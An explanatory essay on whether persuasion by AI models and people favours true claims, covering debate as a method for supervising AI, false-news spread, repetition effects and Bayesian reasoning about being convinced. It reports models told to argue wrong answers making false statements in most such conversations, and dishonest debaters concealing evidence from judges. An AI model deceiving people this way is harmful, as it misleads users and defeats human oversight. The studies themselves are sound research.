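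The human truth advantage of 32 points is too large to put down to chance. GPT-5's advantage of 15 points falls just short of significance, with a margin of error that runs from about zero to 30. That is consistent with the 17 points estimated for confident people in the combined data. The difference between GPT-5 and the human persuaders could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that truth matters less when a model is arguing.

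Even a solid advantage for GPT-5 when it argues for the right answer could have two explanations, either that the answer is right or that it is the model's default. In these experiments, the right answers were also the ones the model would have given if asked, so arguing for a wrong answer also meant arguing against its default. Developers train models to give accurate answers, so models may have had much more practice explaining their default answers than defending the opposite.

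The two explanations lead to different predictions about questions the model gets wrong. Let *t* be the advantage of arguing for the truth and *d* the advantage of arguing for the default position. If the two simply add up, then

truth advantage when the default is right = *t* + *d*

truth advantage when the default is wrong = *t* − *d*

Suppose a model had a truth advantage of 17 points on questions it answers correctly and 3 points on questions it gets wrong. Then *t* would be 10 and *d* would be 7. If *d* were larger than *t*, the model would argue more persuasively for its own wrong answers than for the correct answers to the same questions.

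Jones and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of arguing for the right answer from the effect of arguing for one's own answer in models, because the models' default answers were right. But the human persuaders had all answered the questions themselves first, and were often wrong. The researchers' figures for the final question allow a rough calculation of the difference for humans.

| Persuader's own first answer | Success arguing for right answer | Success arguing for wrong answer | Truth advantage |
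|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 56% | 26% | 30 points |
| Wrong | 74% | 43% | 31 points |

The truth advantage was almost the same in both rows, which gives a *t* of about 30 points and a *d* of about zero. Each of the four groups had only about 30 conversations, so each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Still, this is some evidence that arguing for the right answer can help a persuader who didn't initially believe it.

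Jones and colleagues instead emphasise that, in the same data, persuaders did worst (26%) when they argued for a wrong answer they had rejected themselves, which might mean that people struggle to lie convincingly. But difficulty with lying can't explain why persuaders who had known the right answer also did worse when arguing for it than persuaders who hadn't (56% against 74%). The two groups may have discussed different questions, some of which were easier to change people's minds about.

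None of this shows that *d* is zero for language models. Testing that would require questions that models reliably get wrong, with half the models arguing for their wrong answer and half for the right one.

### What an opponent adds

In all these experiments, the persuader had no opponent. AI safety researchers have also studied debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

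Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with human experts, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The experts had read the stories and could quote from them, and software highlighted genuine quotes so judges knew they were real. In some sessions, two experts argued for opposite answers. In others, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

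Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Experts who argued for the wrong answer in consultancies fooled judges 40% of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with GPT-4 Turbo in place of the human experts. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People with no help were right 60% of the time.

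Even the single experts had a large truth advantage. By the same formula as for the quiz, it was 36 points for GPT-4 Turbo and about 48 points for the human experts, since judges started out close to 50–50. These judges were unsure, yet the advantage almost vanished for unsure people in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

The verified quotes are the most likely reason for the difference. A model arguing for the wrong answer to a physics puzzle can invent a formula, but a debater can't invent a quote that the software will highlight. Khan and colleagues say that without this tool, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story. The judges also had training or practice in the task, and knew that a single expert might well be lying.

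Khan and colleagues then made their models more persuasive by having another model pick the best of several arguments, much as Hackenburg and colleagues later did. The judges in this test, which were also language models, became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive but less accurate when a single consultant did.

Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argued well for right answers because of their training, so the selection mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. If that's correct, a lone model's advantage when arguing for the truth comes partly from its lack of skill at defending falsehoods, and the advantage will shrink as models improve. In Michael and colleagues' study, GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that it gave the right ones away. When it was the only expert, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74%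 when it argued for the right one. Debate between two copies of GPT-4 didn't help judges, who were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% when they heard from a single copy.

When persuaders are skilled, an opponent is useful mainly because it can point out what the other side has left out. The letting agent's paltering would fail if a rival were there to mention the damp. In 52% of the consultancies where Michael and colleagues' judges chose wrongly, the judges had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest expert. The single experts quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, but they left out the parts that would have hurt their case.

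### Where judges still go wrong

Judges still made mistakes after debates, and Michael and colleagues looked into why. A debate could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of wrongly judged debates |
|---|---|
| Honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| Dishonest debater played to the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% |
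| Judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| Judge stopped straight after changing sides | 8% |

There were only about 25 of these debates, so the percentages are rough. Some of the problems should be easy to fix. For example, when a judge stops early, the honest side can't answer the last argument the judge heard, and requiring one more round would prevent that. Making sure the honest side finds the best evidence is harder, and an opponent helps only if it is good enough to spot what the other side is hiding.

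Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges did better. Of the answers they gave with at least 75% confidence after reading a debate, 94% were right, though keeping only those answers meant discarding about a third of the questions.

Judges in these studies had no stake in the stories and no prior opinion about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) instead used contested factual claims about COVID-19 and the climate, with some judges who held mainstream views and others who were sceptical. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite sides over three rounds, or a single copy argued for one side. GPT-4o could cite reference sources in both formats. The researchers concluded that debate helps people assess such claims.

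Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used questions with no agreed answer. If models did better when arguing for their default position, the truth of that position couldn't be the explanation. The researchers gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and disputed questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each question five times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which all the models gave consistent answers. The models then debated one another, sometimes for their default position and sometimes against it, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

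All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own position. This may be weaker evidence than it seems that *d* is greater than zero for language models, because the judge probably had views of its own. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, no matter which models were debating. If models trained in similar ways tend to share opinions, a model that argued for its own position was often arguing for the side the judge already favoured.

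Carro and colleagues also had a version of GPT-5 compare the arguments each debating model wrote for and against its own position. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's position as clearer and more relevant, which fits that explanation. So when models argued against their own positions and lost, it doesn't seem to have been because they argued badly. GPT-5 could have biases too, but it would be odd for a judge to prefer the better arguments and still reject them unless something else was influencing its decision.

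When the debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, the judge usually favoured the one who spoke second, who could reply without being answered in that round. Adding an opponent can therefore introduce one bias while correcting another.

People may be better judges than Haiku was. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people correct their mistakes through debate, while weaker models don't. Haiku's tendency to stick to one side may therefore be a poor guide to how people would respond to the same debates.

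## Does false news spread faster than true news, and does that bear on AI persuasion?

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which argument each person would read. On social media, people mostly read what others have shared. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that false stories on Twitter spread further and faster than true ones. False stories can spread faster without being more convincing, because people share plenty of things they don't believe. When researchers ask people to judge headlines, they rate true ones as far more accurate than false ones.

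### Tracking rumours on Twitter

Vosoughi and colleagues studied rumours that six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, had investigated. They used the websites' verdicts of true, false or mixed, which agreed with one another 95 to 98% of the time. To find the rumours on Twitter, they looked for replies that linked to these websites, traced each reply back to the tweet it answered and collected that tweet's retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

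A cascade is one original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that leads back to it. A rumour can have many cascades. If ten people independently tweet that a bridge has collapsed and nobody retweets them, the rumour has ten cascades, each of size one.

The researchers measured each cascade's size (how many people took part), depth (how many retweets separate the original tweet from the most distant one) and breadth (the largest number of people at any one depth). They also measured structural virality, the average distance between two people in the cascade. Structural virality is low when thousands of fans retweet one celebrity and high when a story passes from friend to friend.

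False stories scored higher on all four measures and spread faster. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. No true story went deeper than 10, but some false stories reached a depth of 19. False political stories spread further and faster than any other kind of false story.

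False stories spread faster even though the people who spread them had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than people who spread true ones. After allowing for such differences between the original posters, the researchers estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Automated accounts don't explain the difference, because the researchers removed them before the main analysis. Adding them back sped up the spread of true and false stories by about the same amount.

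### Which stories the sample leaves out

Fact-checkers don't investigate a random selection of the news. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion* (Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, 2021) reports 82,605 false cascades and only 24,409 true ones in the same data, although most of the news people see is true. The true stories in the sample are ones that somebody doubted enough to check. The search method may add another bias, because a cascade enters the sample only if someone replies with a link to a fact-checking website, and people may be more likely to do that when a false story is already spreading widely.

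Vosoughi and colleagues checked for this problem with a second sample. They ran a rumour-detecting algorithm on 3 million tweets from 2016, and three students researched the rumours it found, leaving out any that the fact-checking websites had covered. The students worked separately and agreed on 90% of the 13,240 cascades. False rumours again spread further, deeper and faster, so the fact-checkers' choices probably didn't produce the original result.

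However, the algorithm searched for rumours, so the second sample may contain little more ordinary news than the first. The study is good evidence that false rumours spread faster than true ones, but much weaker evidence about how either compares with a routine report of an election result.

Counting by cascade may also understate how widely true stories spread. True rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades, perhaps because many people post big news independently instead of retweeting it. In an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, true rumours got more shares each than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues give that study less weight because it was smaller and didn't cover the rise in false news after 2013.

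### Comparing cascades of the same size

A cascade of 10,000 people has more room to be deep and broad than a cascade of ten. If false cascades are larger, they will usually be deeper and broader too, even if true and false stories spread in the same way. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested whether size explained the other differences between true and false cascades.

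Albert Orozco Camacho's slides on the paper describe the procedure. For each true cascade, Juul and Ugander randomly picked a false cascade of the same size, so they matched a true story that reached 100 people with a false one that also reached 100. They discarded every cascade without a match, so the true and false sets had the same distribution of sizes. Then they compared depth, breadth, structural virality and speed again.

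Nearly all the differences disappeared. The method can detect differences in shape, since they remained when Juul and Ugander used it to compare videos, pictures, news and petitions on Twitter. So the findings that false stories spread deeper, broader and faster mostly follow from their cascades being larger, and that finding still stands. But the matching is weak evidence about the very largest false cascades, because few true ones were big enough to pair with them.

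Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains why size can account for so much. In a simple model of contagion, the next event in a cascade is either a new retweet, with probability *p*, or someone losing interest, with probability 1 − *p*. A cascade of *s* people ends after *s* − 1 retweets and *s* losses of interest, so the probability of those events happening in any particular order is

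*p*ˢ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*)ˢ

A more infectious story has a higher *p*, which makes large cascades more common. But a cascade of four people can be a chain or a single tweet with three direct retweets. Both require three retweets and four losses of interest, so raising *p* changes their probabilities by the same factor. Once we know a cascade's size, we therefore can't learn anything more from its shape about how infectious the story was.

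A modest difference in infectiousness can produce a huge difference in reach, because it compounds. Suppose each person who posts a true story prompts 0.5 retweets on average, and each person who posts a false one prompts 70% more, or 0.85. If *R* is this number, then

average cascade size = 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The average true cascade then involves 2 people and the average false one 6.7. At a depth of 10, the false story is expected to reach about 200 times as many people (1.7¹⁰). So a false story that reaches a given depth 20 times as fast isn't necessarily 20 times as appealing to each reader.

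However, true and false stories may not spread in exactly the same way. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) examined individual retweets instead of whole cascades. Even after allowing for cascade size, false rumours drew more retweets than true ones, and the gap widened with distance from the original tweet.

Such findings depend on knowing who retweeted whom, which is the least certain part of the data. Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer the chain. The potential for error grows with the size of the cascade, according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024). Researchers can count the people in a cascade without inferring the chain, so the finding that held up after the matching also rests on the firmest data.

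### Other platforms and AI-generated posts

*Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that false news also had higher structural virality than true news on the Chinese platform Weibo. This could again mainly reflect a difference in cascade size, since larger cascades tend to have higher structural virality.

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms, including X, Bluesky, Truth Social and LinkedIn. When the same person posted links to both lower-quality and higher-quality news sites, the lower-quality links got more engagement, even on left-leaning platforms. Because the study compared each person's posts with one another, the result can't be explained by people with larger followings sharing worse news. But the study rated websites rather than individual stories. A low-quality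 site can publish a true story under a sensational headline, and readers may be responding to the headline.

Researchers have also begun to track AI-generated falsehoods, mostly through X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts from 2023 to early 2025, about 7% of which contained AI-generated material. After controlling for topic, tone and account size, the AI-generated posts got 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than the other misleading posts.

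*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 150,000 notes about misleading images and videos. It counted a post as viral if it was in the top 1% that month for reposts, likes and replies combined. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all image posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. For example, if AI-generated images made up 16% of image posts in a month, they would make up about 25% of the viral ones. The difference came mainly from likes. Real pictures with misleading captions drew more replies and reposts for each like.

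*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) tracked misinformation and AI-generated images across five Reddit communities. It predicted very accurately which images would spread widely from features such as tone, how soon someone first reposted an image and how many communities it reached. Early reposts can help a platform spot a viral image, but they don't explain why people liked it.

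None of these studies compares AI-generated falsehoods with AI-generated truths. The two studies of X cover only misleading posts, and they show that the AI-generated ones get more attention than the others. This is possibly because AI makes striking pictures, which would help a true post just as much.

### Sharing a story without believing it

The AI-generated posts on X also show that less believable posts can be more popular. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate each post's believability to a general audience as low, medium or high. It rated 77% of the AI-generated posts and 62% of the others as low, yet the AI-generated ones spread more. Across all the posts, those rated medium or high got fewer likes than those rated low. The model was told that every post was misleading, which may have lowered its ratings, but human coders who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with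 the ratings.

People may share a story they doubt because they find it funny or want to warn others about it. Science News pointed out that some of the people who retweeted false stories in Vosoughi and colleagues' data may have added comments debunking them. People may also often share a story without considering whether it is true. *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (Stanford News, 2021) describes work by psychologists who encouraged people to think about accuracy before sharing. This reduced the sharing of false news but not of real news, which would be hard to explain if people had already believed everything they shared.

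When researchers ask people directly about accuracy, they rate true news as much more accurate than false news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged true and false news items, mostly headlines. True items were rated 1.12 standard deviations higher on average, a large difference by the usual conventions. True news was rated as more accurate in 298 of the 303 comparisons. In the studies that published individual ratings, about 80% of participants rated true news higher than false news.

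People also doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. Someone who accepted 60% of true headlines and 25% of false ones, for example, would wrongly doubt 40% of the true headlines but wrongly believe only 25% of the false ones. This fits Mercier's view of people as more stubborn than gullible. Participants were more sceptical of headlines that clashed with their politics, but they were about equally good at telling true from false whichever side a headline favoured.

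These results probably overstate how well people judge news. Asking about accuracy makes people think about it, which they may not do while scrolling. The false headlines also came mostly from fact-checking websites, which raises a problem similar to the one with the Twitter sample. Three studies instead collected headlines from news outlets as they came out and had fact-checkers or researchers rate them soon afterwards. Pfänder and Altay report that people in those studies were worse at telling true from false and leaned toward believing too much.

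Someone could be good at spotting false headlines and still be persuaded as much by good arguments for false conclusions as by good arguments for true ones. A headline gives little or no argument for its claim, so people judge it mainly by what they already know. In a persuasion experiment, that knowledge affects the first rating, which researchers subtract from the final one to measure persuasion. Equal persuasion is especially likely among undecided people, like those in the conspiracy experiments, because their existing knowledge hasn't settled the question.

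### Repetition can turn reach into belief

A story that spreads widely is more likely to reach the same person twice, and people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge true and false statements, then repeated the task two and four weeks later with a mixture of old and new statements. People rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether they were true or false.

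The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem truer is that familiar statements are easier to process. True statements are often familiar, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which repetition had this effect even on highly implausible statements and on ones that contradicted people's knowledge.

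*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for small studies, which tend to report inflated effects. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) still found an effect a month after the first exposure. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw trivia statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

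Seeing a false headline a second time is unlikely to make it as believable as a true one, because the increase in belief from repetition (0.37) is only about a third of the gap between true and false headlines (1.12). This comparison is rough because the experiments used different materials. Many repetitions could also have a larger effect.

Repetition helps whichever stories people see most often, so it favours false stories only if they circulate more. A chatbot that keeps restating its conclusion may also persuade partly through repetition, but this would help it no more when the conclusion is false than when it is true.

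### What carries over to AI persuasion

The Twitter data measure which messages people pass on, while the AI experiments measure how one conversation affects one person. True and false stories on Twitter also differed in topic, style and source, and nobody assigned them to readers at random. In the best AI experiments, the same model argues for both sides. The faster spread of false news on Twitter therefore doesn't predict that false arguments will persuade better. Persuasion doesn't reliably predict sharing either. In Costello and colleagues' latest study, three models raised belief in conspiracy theories without significantly increasing people's willingness to post in favour of them.

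Sharing could still affect which AI-written arguments people encounter. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that at each step people are 70% more likely to pass on a wrong answer than a right one, as they were with false stories on Twitter. Wrong answers would make up 16% of those in circulation after one round of sharing, 24% after two, and 61% after five. Someone who mostly sees AI answers that others have posted could read far more errors than someone who asks the chatbot directly, even if wrong answers are no more persuasive than right ones.

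Novelty might help false claims spread and persuade. Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that people share false stories because they are more novel. To test this, they selected about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours and sampled about 25,000 tweets that these users could have seen in the 60 days before retweeting. They used a statistical model to sort the tweets into 200 topics, then measured how far each rumour's mix of topics differed from what the user had been seeing. False rumours differed more than true ones, and people replied to the false ones with more surprise and disgust.

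The researchers said they couldn't claim that novelty causes retweets. Their measure of novelty also captures unusual topics better than unusual claims. A false report that a well-known politician has died might use the same vocabulary as last week's political news and so score as familiar.

Another finding from the same data fits poorly with the novelty explanation. Pröllochs and colleagues found that false rumours spread further than true ones when the language around them expressed anticipation, anger or trust. The effect for surprise was smaller and in the opposite direction. If false stories spread because they surprise people, the most surprising ones should have spread furthest.

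AI experiments provide even less evidence. Participants in Costello and colleagues' first study rated the model as more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory, which novelty could explain, but later data cast doubt on that preference. The political experiments can't separate the effect of novelty from that of information density, because the information prompt called for facts that people were unlikely to know, which raised both.

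Novelty could also hide a truth advantage. Suppose each claim that is new to the reader adds *b* points of persuasion, and true conclusions have an advantage of *t* points when both sides make equally many new claims. Then

measured truth advantage = *t* + *b* × (new claims on the true side − new claims on the false side)

If *t* is 3, *b* is 1, and the true side makes three new claims while the false side makes six, the measured advantage is zero. The two sides would appear equally persuasive, but only because the case for the truth was already familiar.

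To test this, researchers could show individual claims to a separate group and ask which ones they had heard before. A model could then argue for true and false conclusions using either mostly familiar claims or mostly new ones, with the same number of claims in every version. If novelty matters, the new claims should persuade better for both true and false conclusions. Researchers could then estimate *t* by comparing true and false conclusions whose arguments are equally novel. They could also ask participants whether they would share each argument, or let them share it, to see whether novelty affects sharing and belief by similar amounts.

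A second version could give all participants the same arguments but show half of them some of the claims a day earlier. Seeing a claim in advance makes it less novel, but the repetition also makes it more believable. If the arguments persuaded that half less, that would be strong evidence that novelty aids persuasion, since the loss of novelty would have had to outweigh the benefit of repetition. If they persuaded both halves equally well, novelty might have no effect, or the two effects might have cancelled out.

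## What does being persuaded tell you about whether a claim is true?

Researchers can measure a truth advantage because they know which answers are right. Someone who changes their mind after talking with a chatbot knows only that its argument convinced them. At the rates found in experiments, being convinced is by itself weak evidence that the conclusion is true. How often the chatbot argues for true claims and whether the person can check what it said matter much more.

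### From persuasion rates to probabilities

Suppose an adviser argues for a claim. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true, judged before you hear the argument. Let *T* be the chance that the argument persuades you if the claim is true, and *F* the chance that it persuades you if the claim is false.

Imagine hearing 1,000 such arguments, half of them for true claims. In the combined data from Jones and colleagues, who had advisers argue against people's answers to reasoning questions, models succeeded 81% of the time when they were right and 71% when they were wrong. At those rates, 405 of the 500 arguments for true claims would persuade you, and so would 355 of the 500 for false ones. You would change your mind 760 times, and 405 of those changes, or 53%, would be toward the truth. For any values of *p*, *T* and *F*, the same steps give Bayes' rule:

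chance that the claim is true, given that you were persuaded = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after being persuaded = odds before × *T*/*F*

The last term, *T*/*F*, is the likelihood ratio. If it is 2, being persuaded doubles the odds that the claim is true. If it is 1, the odds stay the same, and if it is below 1, they fall.

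| Persuader | *T* | *F* | Likelihood ratio | Result if *p* = 10% | Result if *p* = 50% | Result if *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, combined data | 81% | 71% | 1.14 | 11% | 53% | 91% |
| Human persuaders, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 18% | 66% | 95% |
| GPT-4.5, first experiment | 76% | 82% | 0.93 | 9% | 48% | 89% |

The 48% in the last row shows what an inverted truth advantage would mean, but it doesn't establish that one exists. The gap between 76% and 82% was not statistically significant, and given its margin of error, the 48% could be anywhere from about 44% to 53%.

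The participants' scores are consistent with these figures. In the first experiment, 51% answered the final question correctly before discussing it and 47% did afterwards. In the fourth, where persuaders did better when they were right, accuracy on the final question rose from 50% to 61%.

A given truth advantage is also worth less when it comes from a very persuasive adviser. When *p* is 50%, Bayes' rule simplifies to:

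chance that the claim is true = 50% + truth advantage / (4 × average success rate)

A 10-point advantage adds only about 3 points if the adviser succeeds 76% of the time, but it would add 12.5 points if the adviser succeeded 20% of the time. Being convinced is therefore weak evidence about whether a claim is true when the listener is easily convinced.

A listener who is persuaded by most arguments learns more from one that fails. At the models' combined rates, 19% of arguments for true claims fail, as do 29% of arguments for false ones. If the listener gave a claim a 50% chance of being true beforehand, a failed argument lowers that chance to 40%, a drop of 10 points. A successful argument raises it by only 3 points.

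### Honesty and persuasiveness

In the table, *p* matters far more than the likelihood ratio. Even with GPT-4.5's slightly inverted rates, a claim that starts at 90% ends at 89%. Human persuaders had the best ratio, but a claim they argued for would rise only from 50% to 66%.

In most of these experiments *p* was about 50% because the researchers decided at random whether the adviser would be right. Outside the laboratory, advisers usually choose what to argue for, and you can learn a lot from an honest adviser's choice. Suppose half the flats in a town are damp. You learn nothing when a letting agent who calls every flat dry says that one is dry, so *p* stays at 50%. If another agent inspects each flat and says what they found, *p* could be close to 100% when they call one dry, even if they explain it badly.

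We can separate the two effects by splitting the odds into three parts:

final odds = starting odds × (chance of arguing for the claim if true / chance of arguing for it if false) × *T*/*F*

The middle term depends on the adviser's honesty and knowledge, and the last term depends on how persuasive its arguments are. If an adviser picks the true side of a two-sided question nine times in ten, the middle term is 9. With even starting odds and GPT-4.5's ratio of 0.93, the final odds are about 8.3 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If an adviser picks sides by tossing a coin, the middle term is 1, and its arguments would have to be more than eight times as persuasive when right as when wrong to give you the same confidence.

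Honesty isn't enough to make the middle term large, since a sincere adviser who knows nothing about damp will call flats dry almost at random. A deceptive prompt doesn't necessarily make the term small either, because someone could tell a model to invent evidence for a conclusion that happens to be true.

People can learn about an adviser's reliability from its record, though they don't make full use of it. Participants in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each discussion and later rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the adviser had been wrong. Their ratings averaged 3.0 for an adviser that had been right in the first four discussions, 4.6 for one that had been right in half of them, and 5.6 for one that had always been wrong. The always-wrong adviser still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth discussion.

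A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates an adviser's reliability as (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2). An adviser that has been wrong four times out of four therefore has an estimated 17% chance of being right next time. Given the models' combined persuasion rates, being persuaded by the adviser would raise that estimate only to 19%. Trusting the adviser did these participants little harm, because the researchers had made it equally likely to be right or wrong in the final discussion. If its record had been a fair guide, participants who trusted it would have been wrong most of the time.

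Your confidence can also be a poor guide to *p*. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, so an adviser who disagreed with one of those answers had about a 45% chance of being right, rather than the 10% or less that their confidence would suggest. At the rates estimated for such confident people (77% and 60%), being persuaded raises that chance to about 51%. If their confidence had been justified, it would have risen only from 10% to 12%.

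### Should you believe the opposite?

Even if false claims persuade better than true ones, believing the opposite of whatever convinces you is justified only when you were already close to undecided. With GPT-4.5's rates from the first experiment, a persuasive claim is more likely false than true only if *p* was below 52%. If *p* was 50%, believing the opposite would make you right 52% of the time, a gain of 2 points that may not be real. If *p* was 90%, it would make you right only 11% of the time.

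If an adviser is usually wrong, say with a *p* of 17%, you should bet against what it tells you because of its record, whether or not you find its argument persuasive.

A contrarian is also easy to manipulate. A persuader that knows you reject convincing arguments can argue convincingly for the side it wants you to reject. And if two advisers make convincing arguments for opposite answers, you can't believe the opposite of both.

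The biggest problem with the rule is that it ignores the argument's content. Being persuaded is one fact about your reaction, but the argument contains claims and steps you may be able to check. In the sourdough starter puzzle, for example, you can double the day-9 amount and see that the answer is right, so it would be silly to change your mind because the explanation was persuasive.

In Jones and colleagues' transcripts, models made false statements in 94% of conversations when they argued for a wrong answer, and in 7% when they argued for a right one. These rates suggest how much checking could add. Suppose you could check every statement, and *p* was 50%.

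| What you find | Chance if the answer is right | Chance if it is wrong | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false statement | 93% | 6% | 94% |
| At least one false statement | 7% | 94% | 7% |

Finding no falsehoods in a conversation has a likelihood ratio of 15.5, compared with 1.14 for being persuaded. This probably overstates the benefit of checking, since a model that asserts the wrong answer has already said something false, and that may account for part of the 94%. People also miss some falsehoods when they check. If you noticed the falsehoods in only half the conversations that contained any, an answer would have about a 65% chance of being right when you found none.

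A false statement is stronger evidence that the adviser is wrong when it comes from GPT-5 than when it comes from a person. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of conversations when arguing for a right answer, and many of these were slips in otherwise correct arguments. For example, it repeatedly misjudged how tall Mount Everest would be if the Earth were the size of a billiard ball. Human persuaders made false statements in 35% of such conversations, and one claimed that Everest isn't even a mile tall. When arguing for wrong answers, GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of conversations and people in 88%. If *p* is 50%, catching a false statement lowers the chance that the adviser is right to 5% for GPT-5 but only to 28% for a person.

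All these models had permission to lie. A model that misled you with only true statements would pass the same check, so you would also need to find out what it left out.

### How far can an argument stand on its own?

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, explains why checking an argument can make other evidence redundant. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Knowing nothing else, a listener sensibly trusts the geologist more. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, and the listener understands them and confirms the references, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

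Yudkowsky gives the example of a pavement that is slippery only because of a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. Knowing that it is night makes a slippery pavement more likely, but once you know whether the sprinkler is on, knowing the time doesn't improve your prediction. Similarly, an expert's opinion is evidence because good arguments tend to influence experts, so it adds little once you have the arguments themselves. The same is true of your own reaction to an argument. If you have checked every step of a proof, finding it persuasive adds almost no evidence that it is correct.

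Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know about evidence against a claim, and may rely on experience that is hard to put into words. Readers of the essay objected that, in practice, hardly anyone gets a complete technical argument on a subject they understand. One pointed out that a partial check may miss a single flaw that ruins the argument. Listeners can also think they understand an argument when they don't. The adviser's reliability therefore still matters a great deal for most people asking a chatbot about medicine or economics.

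### Methods that help only the truth

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a related distinction in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls a method of winning disputes symmetric if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, and asymmetric if it works better for people who are right. He counts violence as symmetric, along with emotional rhetoric, which both Martin Luther King and Hitler used successfully. His main example of an asymmetric method is logical debate. In the terms used here, a symmetric method has a likelihood ratio of 1 and an asymmetric one has a ratio above 1.

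Alexander was responding to writers who thought that facts had failed to persuade people and that their side needed better stories. He pointed out that a tobacco company can make a moving documentary as easily as a health agency can. He argued that with symmetric methods, the right side wins only if it happens to have better storytellers. He still thought people should use these methods, because their opponents will.

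His claim for debate applies only under good conditions. Both people must want to be there, respect each other, stick to the subject and be open to changing their minds, with no audience to impress and a phone nearby for looking up simple facts. A chatbot secretly instructed to win fails at least one of these conditions, because it isn't supposed to change its position whatever the person says. So a conversation can be full of reasons and still be a nearly symmetric method. The models in Jones and colleagues' experiments had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01 for people who were 50% confident.

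Alexander calls truth a "weak signal" that becomes clear when many trustworthy people combine their judgements. Combining judgements helps if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. A majority of 1,001 people will be right about 97% of the time if each has an independent 53% chance of being right, but only about 10% of the time if each has a 48% chance. A small persuasive advantage for truth that hardly matters to one listener could therefore matter a lot to a society. But if everyone consults the same model, they may all hear the same mistake, and their judgements won't be independent.

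In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander worried that reasoning itself can favour the wrong side when the arguments for a false conclusion are easy to understand and those against it are hard. He thinks, for example, that the United States should pay members of Congress much more, since slightly better decisions would easily cover the cost. But he expects to lose any quick public debate to someone who asks why millionaires need a raise while single mothers struggle. He also describes losing arguments about his dislike of phone calls because he couldn't put his good reason into words, then making the calls and ending up worse off.

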